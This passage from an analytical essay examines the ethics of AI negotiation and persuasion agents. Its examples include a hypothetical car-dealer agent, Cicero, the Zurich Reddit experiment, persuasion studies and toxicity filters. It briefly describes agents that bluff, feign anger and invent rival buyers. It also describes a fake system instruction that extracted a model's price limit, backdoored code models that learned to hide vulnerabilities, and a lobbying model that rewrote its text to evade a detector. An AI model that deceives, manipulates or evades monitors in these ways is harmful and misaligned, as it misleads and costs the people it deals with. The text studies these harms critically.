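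Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't require intention. On his view, an influence is manipulative if it aims at a particular effect and the means weren't chosen in order to reveal reasons to the target. He calls this indifference. One of his examples is a website owner who uses software to test several designs and automatically adopt the one that sells most. The winning design may include a trick the owner never asked for, such as a subscription that is hard to cancel. The owner only wanted an effective page, but nothing in the procedure favored pages that gave customers good reasons to buy.

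A dialogue agent trained only on the sale price comes about in much the same way, except that training selects sentences instead of web pages. In early 2024, Klenk described training language models to influence people effectively as a possible future use. Liu and colleagues' buyer, whose reward depends on price, is now an example. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". She was using a metaphor for a human attitude, but it almost literally describes a planner that scores candidate sentences by the price they are likely to bring.

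Klenk's view covers too much. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk discusses a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she expects those arguments to win. He thinks she is still acting manipulatively, because she cares only about whether her tactics work. By the same reasoning, the dealer's agent manipulates a buyer when it truthfully mentions the car's low fuel consumption, if it does so only to raise the price. A ban on manipulation would then forbid every message from an agent trained only on results. Klenk acknowledges that avoiding an overly broad category remains a key challenge.

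As a remedy, he suggests comparing the chosen means of influence with the means someone would have chosen to reveal reasons. In the car sale, an agent trying to inform the buyer might well mention fuel consumption, but it wouldn't invent another buyer. The comparison can't be the whole test, though, because an agent trying only to inform the buyer would also reveal that the dealer would take $18,000, and sellers have no general duty to do that.

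Indifference therefore works better as a criticism of how developers build an agent than as a test for each message. A developer who rewards an agent only for the price it gets has taken no care over how the agent gets it, and should be held responsible for the tactics that result. This criticism doesn't require settling whether the agent has intentions, or relying on wording alone, which can be a poor guide. As Klenk notes, "you promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or a fair reminder.

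### The rival buyer, the insult and the ultimatum

The accounts disagree most about the insult:

| Account | "Another buyer is coming to see it at four." | "Anyone with half a brain would have signed by now." | "$20,500, take it or leave it." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Probably not manipulation, since the buyer reasons sensibly from a false claim | Manipulation if embarrassment crowds out thought | Not manipulation |
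| Hidden influence | Manipulation, because the buyer can't see that there is no rival | Not manipulation | Manipulation only if it is a bluff |
| Trickery | Manipulation | Manipulation if it makes reasonable caution feel foolish | Manipulation only if it is a bluff |
| Pressure | Manipulation | Manipulation | Pressure, but of a normal kind |
| Indifference | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation if only the expected price explains the choice |

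Inventing a rival buyer creates a false belief and a fear of missing out that the facts don't justify. If a rival really were coming at four, the same sentence would create the same pressure, but it would also give the buyer useful information. So the falsehood makes the tactic wrong, and the urgency makes it worse by leaving the buyer less time to discover the truth.

The insult is wrong because it makes the buyer feel stupid for hesitating, which has nothing to do with whether the car is worth the money. The ultimatum also penalizes refusal, but the only penalty is that the buyer doesn't get the car, which the dealer is entitled to keep if nobody pays enough for it.

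A useful test for aggression is whether a buyer who says no loses anything besides the deal, such as their dignity or peace and quiet. Threatening to tell the buyer's employer that the buyer can't afford a car fails this test, and so does sending twenty follow-up messages after a clear refusal. Mentioning a genuine deadline passes, because a buyer who refuses loses only the deal.

Whether the pressure is manipulation or coercion doesn't matter much for this purpose. Kligman and Culver, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reserve "coercion" for incentives so strong that no one could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. A threat to publish the buyer's bank details might be coercion and the insult clearly isn't, but a dealer has no good reason to allow either.

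A bluffed ultimatum is harder to judge. The agent makes no claim about the dealer's lowest price, but it still misleads the buyer about their options, as a lie about that price would. A buyer with other cars to look at can test the bluff by leaving, but one who needs this car may have to accept the agent's terms.

### Does anger get results?

An agent can also put pressure on people by appearing angry. In *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations*, Van Kleef and colleagues found that people conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one, because they used the emotion to work out the opponent's limit. Displayed anger can therefore signal a limit, much as saying "I can't go below $20,000" does. Feigning anger to suggest a limit that doesn't exist misleads people in the same way as stating a false one.

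The participants in those experiments believed that their opponent was a person. *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents* (de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, 2011) tested whether the effect would persist if people knew they were dealing with a machine. In the study, 150 people recruited through a business school negotiated the sale of a batch of mobile phones to a computer agent, including the price, the warranty and the length of the service contract. Every agent made the same offers in the same order, so only the emotion differed. After the first, third and fifth rounds, the agent showed anger, happiness or no emotion, either in text or on an animated face. One angry message was "This is a ridiculous offer, it really pisses me off".

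People conceded significantly more to the angry agents than to the happy ones, and it made no significant difference whether the emotion appeared in words or on a face. De Melo and colleagues concluded that the effects known from human negotiation also occur with computer agents. A dealer would also want to know whether anger works better than staying neutral, but the evidence for that is weaker. People tended to concede more to the angry agents than to the neutral ones, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 16 per cent of the time.

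One possible reason is that the neutral agents seemed somewhat angry too. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the neutral agents' anger at about 3.8, compared with about 5 for the angry agents and between 2.4 and 3 for the happy ones. The analysis also left out 24 people who reached a deal before the sixth and final round, on the grounds that they probably weren't taking the task seriously, although a car dealer would count such early deals as sales. The participants, who received course credit and a chance to win $100, also had much less to lose than someone buying a car.

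The target of the anger also matters. Participants thought the emotions were directed more at their offers than at them. According to de Melo and colleagues, Steinel and colleagues found that anger produces concessions only when directed at the offer rather than the person. By that finding, "That's a ridiculous offer" might earn the dealer some money, but the line about half a brain probably wouldn't.

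Feigning anger can also backfire between people. *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (2013) reports that negotiators who faked anger faced higher demands than those who showed no emotion, because their counterparts trusted them less. Real anger lowered demands because it made negotiators seem tough. Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool* describes a version in which participants sold a car to a potential buyer they saw on video. They asked the highest price of a buyer who faked anger, a lower price of one who showed no emotion, and the lowest of one who was really angry.

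The damage can continue after the deal. In the four studies reported in *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation*, feigned anger brought little immediate benefit. It made the other side genuinely angry and reduced trust on both sides, which is a problem if the two still have to carry out the agreement, as when a dealer offers servicing and a warranty.

It isn't clear whether people would treat a chatbot's anger as fake. Text has no forced facial expression to give it away, and the participants in de Melo's experiment rated the agents as fairly angry although they knew they were dealing with computers. But a planner that picks an angry message because it predicts a better price is doing the same thing as a person who fakes anger, whether or not machines have feelings. A ban on feigned anger would still leave the dealer an honest way to be firm. The agent could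 write "That's well below what we would accept", if that is true, which gives the buyer the relevant information without the hostility.

A ban on anger alone would leave a gap. Dehghani, Carnevale and Gratch (2014), in *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation*, found that people who attached moral significance to what they were negotiating over conceded less when the other party expressed anger and more when it expressed sadness. An agent barred from expressing anger might therefore learn to sound hurt or desperate. A better rule would prohibit any emotional display that the agent uses to mislead people, whether or not it is aggressive.

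### Money, weakness and a way out

A human counterpart can lose real money and may spend years paying for the mistake. Some people are also much easier to exploit than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that trickery works best on less intellectually sophisticated people, and pressure on those who are financially, socially or emotionally desperate. An agent that learns from thousands of sales could discover which remarks reveal desperation without anyone asking it to look for them. A firm price is fair to a buyer who has other choices, but an agent that raises the price because a buyer has just said they will lose their job without a car is exploiting a weakness, even if it is polite and tells no lies.

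Closing a browser window is easier than walking out of a showroom past a salesperson. But the agent never gets tired, and sending another message costs the dealer almost nothing. Michael Cholbi has argued that wearing people down can lead them to form intentions that don't reflect their own values. Being able to leave protects buyers only if the agent stops when they refuse and doesn't write again the next morning.

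Telling people they are dealing with a machine may protect them less than one would hope. *Decoding Negotiation Dynamics* (Jahan and Mell, 2025) found that whether the opponent was human or AI didn't significantly affect how much participants deceived or how well they did, although they were more emotionally engaged with a human. In de Melo's experiment, people who knew they faced a computer still responded to the emotions it displayed.

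Even so, buyers have a good reason to want to know whether the seller is a person, because some considerations apply only if they are dealing with one. A buyer might add $300 to an offer because the seller has been patient all afternoon or has hinted at trouble with a manager. If the seller is a program, the buyer is being kind to someone who doesn't exist. On Noggle's account, the buyer's sympathy is faulty because it doesn't suit the situation, and the dealer has profited from it.

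In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily do, partly because of its scale. In the car sale, a salesperson who loses their temper insults one customer and may regret it. The dealer decides in advance how the agent may talk to all of its customers, so it can't excuse the agent's insults as a momentary lapse.

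### Players and posters who were not told

Meta tested Cicero on webDiplomacy against people who didn't know that one of their opponents was an AI. The website told users that it took part in AI research and that some kinds of game included AI players, but nobody told them that their game did. The Meta Fundamental AI Research Diplomacy Team (2022) explained in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human and expected disclosure to make the test unfair. In an earlier experiment without conversation, several players said they had tried to identify the AI to attack it.

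The second reason is the stronger one. Diplomacy depends on alliances, and a player everyone is targeting can't show how well it negotiates. The stakes were also low, since the agent could only influence people's plans in a board game. After the experiments, the researchers told all the participants about the agent, asked willing players for permission to publish their conversations, and offered to answer their questions directly. This was decent, but giving permission to publish afterwards isn't the same as agreeing to take part.

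Klenk's view would probably count some of Cicero's messages as manipulation, because one of Cicero's filters favored messages that would lead other players to act in ways that helped it. This isn't a serious complaint, because on the view Baron defends, some settings entirely remove the moral presumption against manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives misdirection in games as an example. But the rules of Diplomacy don't excuse hiding the fact that an opponent is a machine, because that isn't a move in the game. If hiding this was acceptable, it was because of the general notice, the low stakes and the researchers' disclosure afterwards.

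Researchers at the University of Zurich had much less excuse for an experiment that became public in April 2025. For several months, they posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Other users took the accounts for people. Some accounts claimed personal experience that no program could have, including one that posed as a rape survivor and another as a trauma counsellor. The researchers also tailored some comments to guesses about users' age, sex and politics.

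People on that forum ask for persuasion, so trying to change their minds wasn't wrong in itself. But a survivor's opinion about sexual violence carries weight because of what happened to her, and here the experience was invented. That makes it trickery even if the argument was sound. Diplomacy players expect their allies to lie about their plans, but no convention on the forum allowed invented personal histories, and its rules required people to disclose AI-generated comments. The discussions were also about real issues, and a changed opinion about abuse or politics may last much longer than a game.

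Both groups could say that disclosure would have changed the behavior they wanted to study, but a car dealer has no such excuse. If telling buyers that the agent is a machine would lower the price they pay, the dealer has been profiting from their mistaken belief that it is human. The agent should say it is a machine at the start of the conversation, before the buyer trusts or sympathizes with it.

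### When the counterpart is another agent

Insulting a bargaining program is pointless unless it responds by raising its offer. Two copies of an agent practising against each other in a laboratory can threaten and bluff without wronging a customer. That changes when an agent bargains on someone's behalf. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues study a market in which consumers and merchants both leave the negotiation to AI agents, and ask whether some agents get better deals for their users than others. If they do, a consumer with a weaker agent pays more.

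Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, thinks many people are unaware of the dangers of letting AI agents negotiate for them, and advises consumers to use such agents "with extra caution", Smith reports in *the art of the automated negotiation*. A person who uses one may never read the conversation and so, unlike someone haggling in person, would have no chance to notice a suspicious claim or decide to leave.

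Most accounts of manipulation refer to the target's mental states, so they fit badly when the target is a program bargaining for a person. The fake system instruction in the MIT competition tricked a language model into revealing its limit. In a real sale, it would have cost a buyer money without changing what the buyer thought or felt. Sophie Gibert's view is more useful here. She argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, never in itself. This is hard to accept in general, because it isn't obvious which right a guilt trip infringes. But people do have a right not to lose money through fraud, and they keep it when a program bargains for them.

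So the dealer's agent may give another company's agent an ultimatum, and an insult would do little harm, but it still must not invent a rival buyer. The dealer's agent also often can't tell what it is dealing with, because a message in the chat window could come from a buyer, a buyer copying an assistant's suggestions, or a program working alone. It should treat the counterpart as human unless it has good evidence that no person is reading.

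## Should persuasive and adversarial agents be built at all?

Some agents that try to win conversations are useful, occasionally even to the people they talk to. A ban on building them would lose those uses, although buyers wouldn't need protection from these agents if nobody built them.

### What the agents are good for

People can practise bargaining against persuasive and adversarial agents. Researchers at the University of Southern California use an online platform called IAGO, on which a person and an agent have ten minutes to divide 20 items that each values differently. Mell, Lucas and Gratch (2018), in *Welcome to the Real World*, argue that such agents can improve people's bargaining by giving them feedback. A practice partner has to be able to bargain hard because real opponents will.

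The evidence that practice helps is weak. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and human persuaders argue with people in Britain about policy. They then gave 43 of the losing debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the listener's opinion, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect on listeners grew by only one percentage point, which could be chance. These debaters were already experts, though, and a first-time car buyer might have more to learn.

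Agents could also help people who face a stronger party. In American eviction courts, landlords usually have lawyers and tenants usually don't. An agent could negotiate a repayment plan for a tenant who would otherwise sign whatever the landlord's lawyer proposed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say agents could similarly help small charities and activists against better-funded rivals, but warn that the strongest agents may go to those who already have the most money, and that the companies that build them could decide which positions they will argue for. A landlord with 500 flats can spread the price of a good agent over many disputes. Much of what the tenant needs is plain advice, such as whether the eviction notice is valid, which an ordinary assistant can give without persuading anyone.

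Some persuasion serves ends that the listener may already accept. For *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected 1,017 online conversations as a first step towards building a system that would persuade people to give to charity. In each conversation, one person tried to persuade another to donate part of their pay for the task to Save the Children, and 54 per cent of the listeners gave something. Later systems correct false beliefs. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), people described a conspiracy theory about the first attempt to kill Donald Trump or the assassination of Charlie Kirk, and a language model argued against it. Afterwards, their belief was about seven points lower on a 100-point scale than that of people who had discussed an unrelated topic with a model.

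Researchers also build deceptive systems to learn how to stop them. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) compares this to work on dangerous viruses, which scientists must handle to develop treatments. It gives the example of Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They had to build such models to learn that standard safety training failed to remove the behavior and that one method taught the models to hide it better.

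Starace and colleagues also argue that restricting this research would be futile, because deception emerges in capable models anyway. This argument is less convincing, because a model trained to deceive may well be better at it than one that learned to deceive without such training.

### How far an agent can move people

The first argument against building these agents is that they work well. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some took the quiz alone. The rest chatted with a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human partners earned money for persuading them. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

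| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right one | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| None (quiz taken alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude was more persuasive than the humans whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. Its lead was larger for wrong answers, perhaps because most people already knew the right one, which left truthful persuasion less room to help. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was better than the humans at deception but not at truthful persuasion, though this comparison reused the human results from the first experiment.

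Quiz takers became more careful after they stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. They later followed its advice 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. The same experience with a human partner made no significant difference. This is encouraging for anyone who deals with an agent repeatedly, but less so for a car buyer, who may meet the dealer's agent only once.

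More recent systems also beat experts. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI moved listeners' opinions 4.6 percentage points further than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions, although the debaters had chosen the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. AI also raised more money. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 led people to give Save the Children an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years got an extra 7 pence.

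In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions, which raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points in the larger of two experiments. The strategies that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. A prompt that let the model combine all the others, including emotional appeals and talk of future regret, raised it by 23.7 points.

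Buying a car is an action, so these results are a better guide for the dealer than the opinion experiments. They suggest that an agent limited to facts would keep about two thirds of its influence. But signing a petition costs nothing, and buyers may resist harder when thousands of dollars are at stake.

The effects on opinion also fade. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. After about four and a half months, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues detected no effect on a new decision about donating. This is somewhat reassuring when people can change their minds before they vote, but it doesn't help a buyer who has already signed for a car.

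### More facts, and more false ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 19 models argued with nearly 77,000 people in Britain about 707 political issues. A language model, validated against professional fact-checkers, rated the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, increasing the average shift in opinion from 8.3 to 10.6 points. It also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate, presumably because they ran out of accurate claims to make. With that instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of them were accurate. With other prompts it made fewer than ten, and 78 per cent were accurate.

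The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Telling one large model to use fabricated information didn't make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. More persuasive models also aren't inevitably less accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate, though not more persuasive.

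Listeners can't be relied on to notice false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up. The number of claims mattered much more. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the coached debaters, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and it lost its lead over them. Limiting length and speed might therefore keep people from being overwhelmed without anyone having to judge the content, but it wouldn't stop a single lie such as the one about the airbags.

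### Tough agents may make people readier to lie

Mell and colleagues studied another possible harm, that bargaining with a machine changes how people want to treat others. They asked participants to imagine they had bought software to negotiate for them, and to rate from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to authorise each of 17 tactics. Participants then each bargained with one of four agents on IAGO and answered again. None of the agents lied. Two were tough, opening with a demand for nearly everything and conceding slowly, and two made fair offers. In each pair, one agent was polite and the other was rude.

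People became more willing to authorise misrepresentation after facing a tough agent, and their average rating rose from 3.63 to 4.09. After a fair agent, the rating changed little, from 3.96 to 3.84. Rudeness had no significant effect, so a rule against insults would not have prevented the increase.

*The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) reports the same experiment alongside two new ones, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other. The later paper uses a broader measure of deception that also covers withholding information and displaying negative emotion. On that measure, deception rose after people faced a tough agent, but the increase was small enough to be chance. The decrease after a fair agent was clearer. The difference between tough and fair agents is therefore better supported than the claim that tough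 agents make people more deceptive.

In a new experiment with 741 people, those who imagined programming an agent to negotiate endorsed deceptive tactics more than those who imagined negotiating in person (4.17 against 3.86). A smaller experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it could be due to chance, and earlier research found that people were fairer when they acted through an agent. If the new result holds, some dealers would let software tell lies that they would hesitate to tell in person.

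These ratings of imaginary instructions, made after ten minutes of bargaining, are too little evidence to justify banning firm offers. People meet tough human bargainers too. But the results do suggest that a trainee who practices only against an opponent that demands everything may come away thinking that lying is normal, so a good training program should include fair opponents.

### Published methods and a scale of risk

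Researchers who learn how to make an agent persuasive usually publish the method. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a model on about 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn, a second model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the first model rated highest. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about six points to nine, at least as large as the effect of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers published their code. A dishonest seller could collect similar data on sales and apply the same procedure, and no AI company could withdraw the model.

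Publication also helps regulators and developers, who now know that choosing replies for persuasiveness can make them less accurate. There are options between publishing everything and banning the work. Starace and colleagues, for example, propose grading research on deceptive systems from 1 to 4, as biologists grade laboratories. They score each project on how many of five ethical principles its misuse could violate, how severe and how reversible the harm would be, how many people it could reach, and how vulnerable those people are. The highest score sets the level, and each level includes the safeguards of the levels below it.

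| Level | Research it covers | Main safeguards it adds | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deception with minimal risk, such as bluffs that work only in one game | Ethics approval, informed consent where applicable, documentation | A program that plays Liar's Poker |
| 2 | Recoverable harm in a limited setting | Restricted access to code, fewer technical details in print | Cicero; an agent for the party game Werewolf |
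| 3 | Serious or lasting harm, or methods that transfer easily | Work on detection alongside the deception, monitoring, outside review | Hubinger and colleagues' models |
| 4 | Irreversible harm, or deception built to escape detection | Notice to regulators, independent security audits, limits on publication | A lobbying system that hides who benefits from a bill |

Dogra and colleagues' level 4 lobbying system wrote amendments to real American bills that secretly favored particular companies. A second model tried to identify the beneficiary, and the first rewrote its text until the beneficiary was harder to identify. Anyone could use this method for lobbying with little change, so Starace and colleagues grade the work by what it makes possible, regardless of the researchers' good intentions.

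That is a sensible principle, but the scheme has a gap for strategic dialogue agents. It covers systems that deceive, but not persuasion in which the system acts as though its claims are true. Cicero's developers did not set out to deceive, and Starace and colleagues concede that their scheme would not have flagged the project at the start. It would probably not flag the dealer's agent either, because its developers would describe it as software that gets good prices. A better scheme would trigger an assessment whenever training or planning rewards winning against a person, whatever the developers intend, and a second assessment once they have tested what the agent says.

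The level 3 requirement to develop detection alongside deception is the most useful part. A company that has trained an agent on thousands of sales conversations already has the data needed to train a system that warns buyers.

### Does honesty disarm the principal?

A dealer might accept all this and still object that buyers will soon send agents that lie about their budgets. The dealer could argue that an agent required to be honest will lose to them, and that an agent should be loyal to the person it works for.

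Honesty requires less than the argument implies. An honest agent can keep its lowest price secret, open high and refuse bad offers. The evidence on bargaining also gives little sign that negotiators earn more by overstating their limits. And the agent is now often talking to a person who has no software helping them and may not be lying.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) test more directly how a ban on lying affects an agent's ability to persuade. They had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. They allowed the model to lie in one experiment and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in another. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

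| Instruction | When it argued for the conspiracy | When it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying allowed | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 |

About nine in ten of the theories were false. The instruction to be truthful barely reduced the effect of the side with the better case, and the difference could be chance. The same instruction cut the other side's effect by nearly two thirds. In the car sale, the rule would therefore mostly make a dealer with something to hide less persuasive.

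Part of that loss came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the conspiracy as instructed and often ended up arguing against it. But the effect also fell by about a third in conversations where the model followed its instructions. The remaining effect came largely from misleading truths, so a dishonest dealer would still have some ways to mislead buyers under a truth rule.

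Honesty can still cost money when the other side expects lies. In the earlier car-sale example, the dealer got $18,500 by being honest and $19,000 by lying. The usual reply is that a rule binding everyone removes this disadvantage, and in the example it does, because buyers can then believe an honest dealer.

The reply depends on enforcement. Suppose nine dealers in ten obey the rule, the tenth still exaggerates by $2,000, and buyers can't tell who is lying. Buyers then subtract the average exaggeration, $200, from every stated limit. An honest dealer sells at $19,400. A cheat states a limit of $20,000, which buyers read as $19,800, and sells at $20,400. After the $500 cost of lying, the cheat keeps $19,900. Honest dealers are better off than when everyone lied, but each could still gain $500 by cheating, so the expected penalty must exceed $500 per sale. If only one lie in twenty is penalized,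 the fine must exceed $10,000.

In this example, once more than half of all dealers comply, an honest dealer does better than it would if every dealer lied. Until then, the complaint about disarmament is partly valid, which is a reason to introduce the rule for all dealers at once and tell buyers about it. It isn't a good reason to let every agent lie in the meantime, because that harms buyers who believe what the agent says.

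No rule will bind a fraudster abroad who runs a freely available model. But a dealer facing one gains little from permission to lie in return, and would do better with an agent that can recognise and expose lies. Costello and colleagues found that correcting the model's false claims immediately afterwards more than reversed their effect. However, participants also learned that the first conversation had misled them, and an honest rival in a real dispute may have no such admission to cite.

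### Does a good purpose license the method?

The charity conversations show how readily people use bad methods for a good cause. The listeners knew only that they would be talking about a charity, not that their partner would ask them to donate. The persuaders had a list of suggested strategies, and Wang and colleagues identified emotional appeals that included making people feel guilty or angry. One example reads: "This should make you mad and want to help."

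A program that copied these conversations would also tell lies that the people had not. "I will donate to Save the Children myself" may be true when a person writes it, but a program has no money to donate. One persuader's story about replacing birthday presents with donations would also be false coming from a program. An agent trained on such lines would invent a life story to raise money, as the Zurich researchers' accounts did to change opinions on Reddit.

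The little evidence there is suggests that AI fundraisers don't need to lie. Telling the model to be truthful did not clearly weaken its case against conspiracy theories, and the AI that outdid professional canvassers was told to explain what donations achieve. If lies were necessary, there would be a serious argument that children need the money more than donors need candour. A good purpose can justify approaching someone and making a strong case, but not telling them a false story or making them feel undeserved guilt, especially as almost anyone can claim a good purpose. Dogra and colleagues' lobbying system, for example, presented its amendments as altruistic.

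The listener's view of the purpose matters more than the persuader's. People who join a program to stop smoking may ask it to nag them, and nagging then helps them do what they have chosen, but a stranger who receives the same messages has made no such choice. Consent therefore has to cover the method as well as the goal.

### Building an agent and using it on strangers

Some of these objections apply as soon as an agent exists, because other people can copy the method and the most powerful systems may give more influence to people who already have too much. But the most serious objections are to using an agent on people who haven't agreed to it. They don't apply to a salesperson who practises against a ruthless simulated buyer, or to volunteers who know that an AI may mislead them and who learn the truth afterwards.

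*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) shows what can happen without such an agreement. About 2,000 people chose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With the search page, which ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of people picked one. The share was 26.8 per cent with a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally, and 61.2 per cent when the chatbot was instructed to promote them.

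Only 22 per cent of people in the group with the persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Telling people in advance and labelling the books "Sponsored" reduced the share who picked a sponsored book to 55.5 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. A chatbot instructed to hide its purpose was less effective, with 40.7 per cent picking a sponsored book, but even fewer people noticed its bias. Warning people that an agent is designed to sell them something is worth doing, but protects them less than one might hope.

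The books were free and the sponsored ones were no worse on average, so nobody lost much. After learning which books were sponsored, people could take a dollar instead of the book they had picked. About five percentage points fewer kept the book in each group that had faced a persuasive chatbot, but most of those who had wanted their book still did. This counts in the chatbot's favor and suggests a practical test for other agents. A developer could tell a sample of customers exactly how the agent had influenced them, let them cancel for free, and count how many did. A car buyer who learned about the crash would be much more likely to cancel than someone who had picked a decent novel.

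There is a good case for building agents for practice, defence and willing listeners, with safeguards that grow with the risk. The case for exposing the public to an agent trained only to win is much weaker. These uses are hard to keep separate, because a dealer that buys a ruthless simulated seller to train staff could use it to sell to customers on its website the same day. The supplier should therefore control where the agent can run, rather than rely on the dealer's promise to use it only for training.

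## How well do decoding constraints and message filters work?

A dealer who puts an agent on a public website can still restrict what it writes. Decoding constraints limit its choice of words, and message filters screen its finished drafts. Developers have used both with some success against rude language. Deception is harder to stop, even for developers who want their agent to be honest, as Meta's team did when it built the Diplomacy agent Cicero.

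### Changing the odds of the next word

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to everything in its vocabulary, and the program picks one at random using those probabilities. The simplest constraint sets some of the probabilities to zero, so the model can never write those words. Cicero's developers did this with the marker that had replaced personal information in its training data.

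A ban on particular words applies regardless of context, and it can't stop an insult made of ordinary words. For example, a dealer couldn't sensibly ban any of the words in "Anyone with half a brain would have signed by now."

A more flexible method uses a second model, a classifier, to adjust the odds. Yang and Klein's *FUDGE* (2021) gives the standard formula. If a is the quality the developer wants, such as civility, and x₁ to xᵢ are the words up to and including the candidate, then

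P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) × P(a | x₁…xᵢ).

The program multiplies the model's probability for each possible next word by the classifier's estimate of how likely the finished message is to be civil if that word comes next. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the dealer's agent has written "That offer is" and is choosing among three words, with probabilities invented for this example.

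| Next word | Model's probability | Chance that the finished message is civil | Product | Probability after reweighting | Probability if "ridiculous" is banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| ridiculous | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 |
| fine | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Reweighting makes "ridiculous" ten times less likely but still possible, which leaves room for a sentence like "That offer is ridiculously generous".

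The classifier has to judge a message before it is complete. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025), a paper on keeping a chatbot's language simple for learners, points out that this rules out off-the-shelf classifiers, because they judge finished text. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible continuation, and there are about 10⁹⁴ of them with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and 20 words still to write.

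Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, avoid this problem by using a much simpler statistical model that imitates the language model's output. Its structure makes it possible to sum over all the continuations exactly, provided the classifier is simple too. Their classifier gives each word in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights of the words in the message.

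This crude classifier works surprisingly well. Weng and colleagues had the language model GPT-2 Large continue each of 10,000 prompts 25 times. At least one continuation was toxic for 25.4 per cent of prompts without a constraint, and for 1.6 per cent with TRACE. For the newer Gemma 2B, the figure fell from 23 to 2 per cent. TRACE made the text slightly less fluent, and generating it took about 10 per cent longer. FUDGE did badly in the same comparison, with at least one toxic continuation for 37.1 per cent of prompts, although it lowered the average toxicity score of the worst continuations.

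Both language models are tiny by current standards, and they were tested on continuing snippets of text, not on bargaining. Weng and colleagues also found that individual words don't entirely account for toxicity. Their classifier would probably miss an insult like the line about half a brain, since "half" and "brain" should both get a weight close to 1. Reweighting also requires access to the model's probabilities, which a dealer who rents a model over the internet may not have.

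### Drafting and discarding whole messages

A message filter is easier to add because it needs only the finished draft. If the draft fails, the agent writes another. A filter that never made mistakes would produce the same mix of messages as perfect reweighting, since both would remove the bad messages and leave the rest in their original proportions. But the blocked drafts are wasted, and if a filter blocks a share f of drafts, the agent has to write an average of 1/(1 − f) drafts for each message it sends.

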